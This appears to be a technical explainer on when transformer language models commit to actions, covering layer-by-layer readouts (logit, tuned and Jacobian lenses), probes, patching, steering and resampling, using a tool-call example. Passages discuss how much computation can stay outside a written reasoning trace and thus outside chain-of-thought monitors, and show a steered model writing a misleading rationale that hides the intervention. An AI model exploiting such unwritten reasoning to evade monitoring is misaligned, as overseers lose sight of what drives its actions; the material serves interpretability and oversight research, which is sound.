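# When a Transformer Commits to an Action: Evidence from Its Layers and Its Reasoning

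## How a transformer produces an action, layer by layer and token by token

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each item in its vocabulary is to come next. A program around the network picks one item, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Almost all current models are transformers, which pass the input through a stack of similar layers to produce the prediction. Developers also connect models to tools, so that some of the output is commands that other software carries out, such as sending a message or refunding an order. An "action" here is any outcome of this process that someone might care about, such as a single word, an answer, a refusal, a tool call or a move in a game. The action becomes fixed at some point in the process, though "fixed" can mean anything from a tendency that a researcher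 can detect to an outcome that nothing later would change.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small model with publicly available weights, the request "play baby Shark". The model's only tool was `set_volume`, a function that adjusts audio volume, so it had no way to play a song. It could either call `set_volume` anyway, which would be a mistake, or reply that it could not play music. Without intervention, it did the latter. The model selected that outcome at some point between receiving the request and replying.

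### One forward pass

Before the text reaches the network, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often shorter than words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). In a typical tool-using setup, the prompt contains not only the user's three words but also role instructions, a description of each tool and a template for the format of a tool call. These additions can total several hundred tokens.

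Every token occupies a position in the sequence, and at every position the model starts with a vector (a long list of numbers) that stands for the token there. The layers then work on these vectors. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, and one run of the input through all of them is a forward pass. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms what has accumulated at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two steps of layer *l* as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

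h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector after layer 20 is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of the first 20 layers. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A later layer can outweigh an earlier contribution or cancel it by adding its opposite. This is one reason an early lean towards an action is weak evidence of how the run will end.

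Attention consists of parallel units called heads, and Qwen3-4B has 32 in each layer. A head computes a "query" vector for the position that is taking in information, and a "key" and a "value" vector for each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head adds to the residual stream. A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so in the song example the position of the word "play" has no access to the tokens after it. The last position of the prompt can draw on the whole prompt, and anything the model computes about the mismatch between the request and the tool must reach that position before it can affect the first token of the response.

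After the last layer, an output layer turns the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Only the prediction at the last position is needed to continue the text.

The network outputs these probabilities, and the surrounding program uses them to choose a token. Under greedy decoding, it takes the most probable token. Under sampling, it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose the marker that opens a tool call has a probability of 0.3 and the first word of an ordinary reply has the remaining 0.7. Greedy decoding will never call `set_volume` at this point, while sampling will call it in about three runs out of ten. Under sampling, then, the layers determine only the probability of the action, and the outcome stays uncertain unless that probability is close to 0 or 1. Experiments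 on commitment usually study the top-ranked token, which leaves out the randomness of sampling.

For some models, the choice between calling a tool and answering in words depends on a single token. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, used the fact that Qwen3 models begin a tool call with a special marker. When the model responds without reasoning first, whether it calls a tool depends only on whether that marker ranks first among the candidates for the first token.

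### The reasoning trace

Each forward pass produces one token, which the program appends to the input before running the model again. Reasoning models use this loop to write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Qwen3 models can work with or without a trace. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that in thinking mode the model fills a marked block with reasoning before it responds, while in non-thinking mode the program inserts an empty block and the model responds immediately. Researchers can therefore give the same request to the same weights with and without a trace.

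In the song example, the model generated a trace of about ninety words, which took at least ninety forward passes. The trace restates the request and lays out the reasoning: `set_volume` is the only function, and changing the volume does not play anything, so the model should tell the user this and perhaps offer to adjust the volume. The choice between the tool-call marker and ordinary text therefore comes at the first token after the trace, much later than in non-thinking mode.

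### Depth and position

The action could become fixed in two orders, depth and position. Depth refers to the layer at which the outcome takes shape within one forward pass, and position refers to the token of the prompt, the trace or the response at which it takes shape. On a grid with the layers stacked upwards and the tokens running from left to right, depth is the vertical order and position is the horizontal one.

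Knowing the layer at which an action takes shape doesn't tell us the token at which it does, or the reverse. The refusal to play the song might take shape at layer 30 of 36, which is late in depth, but at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. Or it might take shape only near the end of the reasoning trace. By then the text already includes the statement that the model can't play the song, and the next pass might need only a few layers to favour a refusal. A claim that a model "decides early" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether "early" refers to layers or tokens.

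Gong and colleagues observed both orders, layer by layer and token by token, in a single pass. They built pairs of coding prompts that differ in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss". In the pairs they kept, Qwen3-8B (also 36 layers) calls a tool for the first verb and answers in text for the second. They then ran the "discuss" prompt while replacing its internal state, at one layer and one position, with the state from the "write" run. In the lower layers, the replacement had its effect at the verb. In higher layers, it had its effect at the last position of the prompt, and at layer 24 a replacement there restored the tool call in every held-out pair. The information had moved up through the layers and, by attention, rightward through the text. At that last position, the two prompts' states hardly differed along the direction that controls the call through the first fifteen layers, and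 the gap widened sharply between layers 20 and 23. The change was sharp partly because Gong and colleagues kept only pairs in which one verb flips the outcome. A request like "play baby Shark", where the difficulty lies in how the request fits the tool, could have a messier path.

How information moves from one pass to the next depends on whether the model has written it down. Attention can carry the state at layer 20 of one position to layer 21 of any later position, and from there further up. It cannot carry that state to layer 5 of a later position, because layer 5 draws only on what layer 4 produced. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes unwritten information as moving only "up" or "right". A written token is the exception, because it comes out at the top of the stack and enters the next pass at the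 bottom, where all the layers can work on it again. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasoning trace as a working memory that a transformer needs for any sufficiently long chain of reasoning steps.

The two routes carry very different amounts of information. A choice among 151,669 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits and does not include the token's probability, so a token chosen with a probability of 0.51 looks the same in the text as one chosen with 0.99. The internal state behind that choice holds thousands of numbers, and later positions can still access it through attention. A leaning towards calling `set_volume` could therefore persist across the whole trace without appearing in the text. A long calculation could not stay hidden in the same way, because it would need more layers than the model has.

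Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify that limit by counting the elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, on the longest path between one written token and the next. Their upper bound is 4,490 for the smallest of four Gemma 3 models from Google and 11,662 for the largest, which is only modestly deeper despite having 27 times as many parameters. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), which counts slightly differently, found no open-source reasoning model above 17,000.

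Some new models don't fit the grid. Some experimental designs skip the written token and feed the final internal state back in at the bottom, which removes the bottleneck. Others, called looped transformers, send the state through the same layers several times within one pass, so "layer 24" is ambiguous unless the loop iteration is also specified. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported that OpenAI built part of its Astra model this way. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has responded that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

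### Tools for finding the moment

Researchers use several techniques to locate an action on the grid. Some are readouts, procedures that show which action the model favours partway through its computation.

- The logit lens applies the output layer to an intermediate residual stream, as if the remaining layers did not exist, and lists the tokens that come out on top. A tuned lens first applies a learned correction for each layer, because intermediate layers may store information in a different format from the last one.
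- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as "will call a tool", from the internal state. They can apply it to the pre-reasoning state, which is the state at the last prompt token before any reasoning exists; for the song request, the probe of Esakkiraja and colleagues put the probability of a tool call at 0.16.
- Forced answering cuts the trace off at some point and makes the model answer at once.
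- Activation patching is the replacement that Gong and colleagues performed: copy an internal state from one run into another and see whether the output changes.
- Steering adds a chosen direction to the internal state while the model runs. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that adding the difference between two tools' vectors switched the call to the other tool in 56 to 78% of held-out tool pairs, across eight models.

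Lenses and probes read a model's internal states without changing them. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on information that the later layers never use, so decoding an action doesn't show that the action is fixed. Patching and steering test whether a state affects what the model does, but they put the model into a condition that it might never reach by itself.

### What depends on the timing

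A developer who wants to stop the mistaken call to `set_volume` by changing the model's internal state needs to choose the right layer. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) finds that steering whether a model calls a tool works best in a band of middle-to-late layers. Before that band, the representation that the steering targets has not yet formed. After it, the added vector increasingly changes the output scores directly rather than the choice behind them. Token position could also limit when an intervention works. A sentence inserted halfway through the trace can still correct the outcome if it is open until the end, but may come too late if the outcome was settled at the last prompt token.

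Where to monitor a model depends on when it commits to an action. Korbak and colleagues describe monitors that read the reasoning trace and flag suspicious behaviour before the action goes through. Their argument for relying on such monitors is strongest for hard tasks, which a model cannot complete without writing down its intermediate steps. Choosing between one tool and an apology is easy enough to do in a single forward pass, as non-thinking mode demonstrates, so the architecture does not force the model to write out the choice. A probe on the model's state before reasoning begins might detect the choice sooner, provided that what the probe detects is what later drives the action.

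The timing also affects how much to trust the trace as an explanation. Esakkiraja and colleagues ran the song request again while adding a vector that steered the model towards a tool call. In the new trace, the model again noted that the request was about playing music and that the tool only changed the volume. It then reasoned that the user might want the song played, that `set_volume` was the available function, and that the correct action was therefore to set the volume to 100. It made the call. The trace contains a poor argument for the call and no sign of the added vector. The original trace contains a much better argument, but that does not show that the argument produced the refusal.

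## What it can mean for a model to have committed

Qwen3-4B declined to play "baby Shark". The question of when that refusal became fixed has at least five answers, because "the model has committed" can mean any of the following:

- The refusal is predictable from the input. Someone who reads the request and the tool list can forecast it without looking inside the model.
- The refusal is decodable. A probe can recover it from the model's activations.
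- The readout has stabilised. The procedure that shows the favoured action now gives the refusal and keeps giving it to the end.
- Replacing the internal state at one place is enough to change the action, for example by copying in the state from a run that ended in a tool call.
- Nothing that normally follows will reverse it. However the model continues from here, it nearly always ends up refusing.

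Predictability is the weakest of these senses, since a forecaster could correctly predict the refusal before anyone has run the model. Some authors still call it commitment. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) predicts wrong answers from signs of uncertainty in the opening tokens of a trace, and its "commitment point" is the number of opening tokens that gives the best predictions. For one small Qwen model on graduate-level science questions, that number was 512. It measures how much of the trace an observer needs to see, not when the outcome was settled, which could have been at token 50 or after token 512.

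Decodability is often not much stronger than predictability from the prompt, because any information in the prompt that predicts the action can probably also be recovered from the model's state at the last prompt token.

Replacement tests the model's machinery directly. At the top layer, replacing the state at the last prompt position is bound to succeed, because the output layer uses only that state, so the informative result is the earliest layer at which a replacement works. In the verb-swapping experiment of Gong and colleagues, the word "commitment" is justified even though an intervention there can still change the action, because replacements at the verb stopped working in the higher layers, where the choice no longer depended on the state at the verb.

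### The stabilisation point

Most published commitment points are stabilisation points, and one formula covers nearly all of them. Let *k* number the places where a researcher takes a reading, which may be layers or sentences of a trace. Let R(*k*) be the action that the readout gives at *k*, and *a* the action that the model finally takes. Then

k* = min { k : R(j) = a for every j ≥ k }

This is the smallest *k* such that the readout matches the final action at *k* and at every larger value.

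The layer version of commitment comes from image recognition. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) measures how hard an image is for a network. At each layer, it finds the 30 training images whose representations are nearest to that of the given image and takes their most common label. The image's "prediction depth" is the earliest layer from which this label matches the network's final label at every layer. Prediction depth was small for typical images and large for confusing or mislabelled ones.

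Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, applied the measure to language models, using a tuned lens instead of nearest-neighbour votes. They described prediction depth as the layer at which the model "commits" to its answer, where Baldock and colleagues had hedged with the word "effectively". "Commits" is too strong, because prediction depth only shows when the readout stops changing, and later layers could still be doing work that the output depends on.

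The same formula applies to points along the reasoning trace. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze. They cut its reasoning off at many points and forced a choice between left, right, up and down. Their commitment point is the earliest cut after which the preferred move never changes.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) uses a variant for addition problems that replaces the model's final action with the correct sum. Under this variant, a trace that reaches a wrong sum in its second line and never changes it counts as uncommitted. Dalton paired models that wrote traces with models that answered from them, and in the least successful pairing 60% of the traces had no commitment point. Some of those cases must be due to poor arithmetic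 rather than late decisions. The model's own final action is therefore a better standard for judging when an action becomes fixed.

Even with the right standard, it is easy to read too much into the formula. It needs the finished trace, so nobody can apply it while the model is still writing. It also returns a value whenever the last reading matches the action, however bad the readout. A readout that picked between two actions at random, with equal odds, at every step would still stabilise, on average one step before the end. One that always gave "refuse" would date every refusal to the start of the trace. Widely spaced readings also miss brief reversals, which makes the point look earlier than it is.

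### The finite-answer theory

A readout can also come straight from the model's own probabilities, with no probe to train. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, build what they call a finite-answer theory of commitment on this basis. They fix a short list of possible answers and, for each, the wordings that would express it, such as "Verdict: yes". At any point ξ in the text, the score of a wording *y* is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly those tokens next:

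S(y | ξ) = log p(y₁ | ξ) + log p(y₂ | ξ, y₁) + …

Where an answer has several wordings, they add up the probabilities before taking the logarithm. For a yes-or-no question, the quantity of interest is the difference between the two scores:

δ(ξ) = S(yes | ξ) − S(no | ξ)

δ is the log-odds of "yes" against "no". At δ = 0 the two are equally likely. At δ = 2 "yes" has about 88% of the probability that the two answers share, and at δ = −2 it has about 12%.

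δ depends only on how the two answers split the probability they share, however small that probability is. Halfway through a calculation, the model is very unlikely to write either verdict next. If "yes" has a probability of one in a million and "no" one in twenty million, δ is still about 3, which looks like 95% confidence. Zhang and colleagues accept this and describe δ as a projection onto the chosen wordings, not as a belief.

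Their commitment time is the earliest token before the verdict at which δ favours the model's eventual answer by at least 2 and after which δ does not change sides before the verdict. This is the stabilisation formula with a minimum margin at the starting point. The margin may shrink afterwards, as long as the favoured answer stays the same. The "lead" is the number of tokens from the commitment time to the verdict.

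They tested the definition on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which filled in a five-line template to decide, for instance, whether the sum of four numbers is even. The mean lead was between 17 and 31 tokens across four versions of the task, but only between 3.5 and 13.7 in a replication with a stricter output format. The short leads came from the parity questions. In the original template, the model writes "even" or "odd" on the line just before the verdict, so a lead of four tokens may be little more than the distance from that word to the "yes" or "no" that follows from it.

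The measure δ tracks what the model is going to write, whether or not it is true. In a comparison task, δ settled ahead of time on the wrong answer in eight runs. It also detects commitment much better in hindsight than in advance. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple live rule that declares commitment once δ has reached a size of 2 and kept the same sign for three readings. On the parity tasks, the declared answer matched the eventual one only 51 to 52% of the time, because early leanings kept flipping. Rules they tuned on other runs of the same task did far better, at 89% or more in the stricter replication, but those rules also used how far through the template the model was.

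### The largest jump

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, locate commitment differently. They cut the trace after each sentence *i*, make the model answer, and record *p*ᵢ, its confidence in whichever answer comes out on top. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest single rise:

i* = argmax over i of (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)

The rule suits traces in which confidence jumps once and stays high. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. But the definition does not require the answer to stay the same after the jump.

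Here is an invented trace for the song request in which it does not. After each of ten sentences, a researcher forces the model to choose between calling `set_volume` and replying in words. The model finally replies in words.

| Sentences written | Probability of call | Probability of reply | Favoured action | Change in top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 | call | |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | call | −0.04 |
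| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | call | +0.02 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | call | +0.35 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | call | −0.03 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.14 | call | −0.06 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.22 | call | −0.08 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.44 | call | −0.22 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.56 | reply | 0.00 |
| 9 | 0.26 | 0.74 | reply | +0.18 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | reply | +0.16 |

The largest jump is at sentence 3, where the model favours the action it will not take. The stabilisation point is sentence 8. Tracking only the probability of the reply does not reconcile the two, because that probability rises most at sentence 7, when the call is still more probable. If we also require the log-odds margin of 2, commitment moves to sentence 10. The four criteria give four different commitment points for the same trace, and none of them results from a measurement error.

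The largest jump marks the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. The stabilisation point is where a researcher could cut the trace without changing the action, so it is closer to what "fixed" ought to mean.

The rules probably agree most of the time in the data of Scalena and colleagues, since nearly all confident guesses after the boundary matched the final answer. But they had dropped every trace in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5, which favours traces with a big leap in confidence. The maze agent of Okcu and colleagues changed its preferred move six times on average before settling, which leaves far more room for the rules to disagree.

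### Fixed against what?

Under greedy decoding, the prompt and the weights determine every token of the trace and the action that follows. The refusal to play the song was therefore fixed as soon as the user sent the request, as any action would be. A researcher could stop the run after any sentence, restart it from there and get the same refusal each time. Zhang and colleagues point out that this agreement is a tautology, because the restarted run repeats the rest of the original. Sampling alone does not remove the problem, because a run with a known random seed is just as determined.

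An action is therefore "fixed" only relative to some set of alternatives. A researcher can redraw the random choices, or intervene on the text or the internal state, and see whether the action stays the same. Without either kind of change, every action counts as committed from the start, so calling one "fixed" doesn't distinguish it from any other.

The program samples a token only after the last layer, so the states at all positions after layer 1 already determine the output probabilities. The last of the five senses, that nothing that normally follows will reverse the action, is therefore trivially true at every layer and is informative only across tokens. A claim about the layer at which a model commits has to be based on a readout or on interventions.

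Redrawing works well along the tokens. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) goes through a finished response from GPT-3.5 one token at a time. At each position it tries the other tokens the model might plausibly have written, samples many completions from each, and weights the resulting answers by the tokens' probabilities. This gives a distribution over final answers at every position. For one trivia question, the correct actress was the leading answer until token 34, where the distribution suddenly collapsed onto a wrong one. *Forking Fast* (2026), which reduces the computation the method needs, describes the general pattern as stable stretches separated by sharp changes, some caused by a single token.

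*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of all continuations that end in the same answer an "answer basin". The basin's mass is the total probability of those continuations, which is what such sampling estimates. In this sense, a model has committed once a single basin holds nearly all the mass. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at 98% of resampled traces. It uses mathematics problems that its model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so the prompt alone had not settled whether the answer would be right.

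A resampling probability limits how many runs can later turn towards a different action. If 98% of the continuations from some sentence end in a refusal and 2% end in a call, at most 4% can ever reach a point from which at least half of the continuations end in a call. This is because at least half of the runs that reach such a point will make the call, and only 2% of all runs do. Forced answering gives no such limit, because a model may give one answer when interrupted and reliably reach another when allowed to continue.

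The outcome that becomes fixed can also be a failure. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed traces by Qwen3-4B on problems from a mathematics competition, cut each trace at ten points, and let the model continue 16 times from each cut. In the traces it presents, the model often recovered from the early cuts, but at some later cut the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low.

### Where the senses come apart

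Suppose a model can multiply 17 by 24 only by writing out the steps. It guesses wrongly if forced to answer before it has written anything, but reaches 408 in practically every run if allowed to work. The outcome is fixed from the start when measured by resampling, but forced answers stabilise only near the end, and a probe on the model's state before it reasons may find no trace of 408. Bogdan and colleagues object to forced answering on the grounds that if a model reliably writes a necessary step late in the trace, readings taken before that step will miss how much was already settled.

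The opposite mismatch occurs when a model stores a signal without using it. Dalton trained probes to recover whether a column of an addition receives a carry from the column before it. At the last prompt token, the probes were right 71 to 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Dalton then shifted the state along the probe's direction to the value for the opposite carry. If the model relied on that direction, its preference should have moved towards the sum with the changed digit, but it moved no more than it did under random shifts of the same size. Zhang and colleagues could also predict δ well from the activations, but their strongest intervention moved it by only about 0.12, against a typical margin of 2.6, and changed no written verdict. Neither result proves that the model doesn't use the information, since it may spread the information over several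 tokens or layers, where an edit at a single place would miss it.

A choice can also be firm and still easy to overturn. At various points in the maze agent's reasoning, Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the second-choice move was correct, then forced the agent to choose immediately. When the agent gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, the choice switched every time. At 0.95 or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases, whereas a neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases overall. The agent would rarely have written the added sentence itself, so resampling would have shown an action close to settled, even though an edit to the text could often overturn it. Further reasoning after the added sentence might have undone some of the switches.

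Deleting text can also mislead in the other direction. *Thought Branches* (2025) finds that reasoning models often regenerate an idea after a researcher removes it, and measures an idea's "resilience" by how many removals it takes to keep it out of the rest of the trace. Suppose a researcher deletes the sentence in which Qwen3-4B notes that `set_volume` cannot play music, and the model still refuses. The refusal may have been determined before that sentence, or the model may have made the same point again two lines later and refused because of it. To distinguish these cases, the researcher has to keep the idea out of the rest of the trace and check whether the model still refuses.

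## Reading the prediction at each layer

A single forward pass has no intermediate steps to resample, so a researcher who wants to know at which layer Qwen3-4B shifted towards refusing to play "baby Shark" has to read the intermediate states or change them. Reading them takes less work, and many claims about how deep in the stack a model commits rely on it. The layer identified this way depends considerably on the readout method.

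### The logit lens and the tuned lens

nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took the output layer of GPT-2, which normally receives only the vector after the last layer, and applied it to the vectors in between. Write hₗ for the residual stream at one position after layer *l*, *n* for the number of layers, W for the output layer's matrix and "norm" for the rescaling that comes before it. The model's own prediction p and the logit lens prediction qₗ are then

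p = softmax(W · norm(hₙ))

qₗ = softmax(W · norm(hₗ))

The only difference is that the logit lens leaves out everything that the layers after *l* add to hₗ.

On a 48-layer GPT-2, the predictions at early layers were often wrong but plausible. After "model with 175", where the real text has "billion", the lens showed "million" and then, at later layers, a comma. Another prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began to repeat it. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the final layers, even though the first copy was available to the model throughout. nostalgebraist cautioned that the lens shows only some of what is in the activations.

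The architecture doesn't guarantee that the lens will work. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer, undo the rotations at the end and produce the same text, but the lens would return gibberish. The lens partly fails on some real models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top prediction for the next token was often just the current input token in more than half of the layers.

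They give two main reasons. First, the later layers' additions do not average out to zero. Suppose that at layer 20 of the song request, the first word of a refusal has a score of 3 and the tool-call marker has a score of 1, and that the later layers add about 4 to the marker on nearly every prompt, regardless of its content. The logit lens puts the refusal ahead by 2, but the marker is on course to finish ahead by about 2, so the model would make the call. Second, the model may store the same information along different directions at different layers, which is called drift, and the output layer is matched only to the directions used at the top. A few dimensions have very large values at some layers but not at others, which makes the mismatch worse.

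The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix Aₗ and a learned vector bₗ for each layer:

tₗ = softmax(W · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

The vector bₗ can supply the constant that the later layers usually add, such as the 4 points for the marker, and Aₗ translates from the layer's own directions into those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained Aₗ and bₗ on ordinary text to bring tₗ as close as possible to p. The logit lens, which lacks these corrections, favoured some tokens in GPT-Neo-2.7B so consistently that its average prediction was 4 to 5 bits from the model's own at most layers. By the same measure, two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

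A trained readout could rely on information that the model does not use, so Belrose and colleagues also ran a causal check. They searched for the directions that most affect the tuned lens's output, erased each one from the model's state, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. They also tested, on a smaller Pythia model, whether an edit to the state moved both outputs in the same direction, regardless of the size of the change. The agreement was weaker in the lower layers, where evidence of early commitment would have to come from.

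The choice of lens can reverse a result. Belrose and colleagues computed the prediction depth of test examples for Pythia 12B and compared it with the training step after which the model's answer stopped changing. Examples that the model learns later in training should have answers that settle in later layers. On a task about whether two questions are duplicates, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens but −0.34 with the logit lens, which tended to show answers settling in earlier layers for examples learned later.

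The tuned lens can err in the opposite direction and make commitment look too early, because it is trained to predict the final output from whatever is in the state. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, relay an objection by Gurnee and colleagues that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer on prompts with an unstated intermediate step. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the model may need to get to "heart" before it can get to "four". If states that contain "heart" usually lead to "four", the lens can give "four" while the model is still at "heart".

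Gurnee and colleagues proposed a different correction, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It replaces the layers above *l* with a matrix Jₗ, which records how a small change to the state at layer *l* alters the final-layer states at that position and later ones, on average over ordinary text:

jₗ = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

If Jₗ leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Barez and colleagues describe its aim as finding what the model is computing now instead of what it will predict. This difference matters for dating an action, because a tuned lens gives a layer from which a simple map can decode the action, while the intermediate content that the Jacobian lens is meant to find may still be developing into one.

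### When the top token stops changing

The saturation layer is the layer from which a lens's top token no longer changes. *Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) extends the definition to lower-ranked tokens, so the *k*-th saturation layer is the one from which the *k*-th ranked token no longer changes.

They applied the logit lens to 60,000 tokens of news text in the same 48-layer GPT-2 and found that the five highest-ranked tokens tend to become stable in order of rank, from first to fifth. They saw the same tendency in an image classifier and, for the first three ranks, in a speech recogniser. To leave enough layers for the lower ranks to settle, they analysed only cases in which the top token was stable by 85% of the depth, so the finding doesn't cover cases in which GPT-2 settles on its top token in roughly the last seven layers.

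Lioubashevski and colleagues interpret the order in which the top tokens settle as a series of tasks, in which the model picks the first token and then switches to picking the second. This is hard to accept as an account of deciding, because in their own control, a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, also settled its top four tokens in order. The spacing of the scores may be enough to explain the order. The highest scores usually lie further apart than the ones below them, so a late change of a given size is more likely to swap the fourth and fifth tokens than the first and second.

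They also tried to trigger the switch directly. They took pairs of positions in one text where GPT-2 predicts the same next word but settles on it at different depths, for example "artist" at layer 25 in one case and layer 40 in the other. When they copied the state from layer 25 of the early case into layer 26 of the late case, "artist" usually became the stable prediction at that layer. States from before the saturation layer almost never had this effect. But copying the whole vector also carries over the early case's computation, which would have kept "artist" as the top prediction anyway. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a separate switch exists.

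Lioubashevski and colleagues also found that later layers keep reordering the other candidates after the top token has settled. When GPT-2's top token was wrong, the runner-up was correct 32% of the time if it had been stable for at least seven layers, and 17% of the time if it was still changing at the last layer. These later changes don't affect the output under greedy decoding, but they can under sampling. Suppose that in the song request, the refusal ranks first from layer 28 onwards, but its probability falls from 0.99 at that layer to 0.60 at the last, with the rest going to the tool call. The saturation layer is 28, as it would be if the probability had stayed at 0.99, but the layers after it have raised the share of runs in which the model makes the call from 1% to 40%.

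### Common words first, choices later

A saturation layer gives no information about the tokens that ranked first at earlier layers and were later replaced. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) counted these tokens in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* by applying the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B while the models continued passages from Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in the language, such as "the", compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions.

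Across the models, the final layer had replaced roughly 60 to 80% of these early top predictions, and close to 100% when the first layer's top prediction was a rare word. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine" because the model has little context at first, so it predicts common words and then revises those predictions in later layers.

The early guesses may come from the lens rather than the model. A tuned lens, which researchers train to match the final output, will predict common words wherever the state contains little information about that output, since that is the best available forecast. The logit lens, which has no such training, mostly shows rare tokens in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute that to the logit lens's failure to decode early states, and they tested whether the tuned lens was creating the preference for common words. They retrained it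 with the weight of the word "the" in the training objective cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. This makes a simple frequency bias in the training unlikely, but it doesn't show that the model itself has made the prediction. Whether the guess comes from the lens or the model, the top token in the first few layers is very poor evidence of what the model will write.

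Some tokens need more layers than others. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 of 32, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. When Pythia-6.9B correctly answered with a three-token fact, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Once the first token is in the text, it rules out many of the alternatives for the rest. The same may well hold for a tool call, where the opening marker already excludes an ordinary reply.

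The experiments on questions with fixed options are closest to a choice between actions. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four tasks, each with four worked examples in the prompt. In one, MMLU, the model answers exam questions with A, B, C or D, and in another it labels a film review "positive" or "negative". In the tuned lens's predictions, the valid options rose together to the top of the vocabulary ranking within about the first half of the layers, and the model chose among them in the second half. On the exam questions, the leading letter kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the reviews, "positive" led on average until the last layer, whatever the model went on to answer.

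To check this without a lens, Gupta and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model on a film review, took the state at the position just before the label, and copied it into the same layer of a run on an exam question. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters, so the later layers could still gather the right options. When they patched a layer after a transition around the middle of the stack, the model answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative".

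The transition layers found by patching and by the lens agreed well in three of the models. The lens criterion required all the top-ranked tokens to be valid options. In Llama3-8B, the lens gave a later layer than patching because "neutral", which was not an option, ranked near the top for the reviews, and a lower-case letter was sometimes among the top four tokens for the exam questions. The model had therefore changed tasks before it met the lens criterion.

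The patching result supports only the first half of the two-phase account. It identifies the layer at which the answer position has taken on one task's set of options. The curve would look the same whether the copied state already held "positive" as its final answer or still left both labels open. Only the lens provides evidence that the model chooses between them in the second phase. Patching between two exam questions with different answers would test that claim more directly.

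Researchers can also use a lens to test whether hesitant answers settle at later layers. Kim and colleagues compared right and wrong answers in five models on eleven datasets. The probability of the eventual answer rose abruptly at about the same layers in both groups. Wrong answers settled later in 97% of model-task pairs, but the correlation between settling late and being wrong was below 0.3 in 80% of them. A late saturation layer is therefore only weak evidence of an error.

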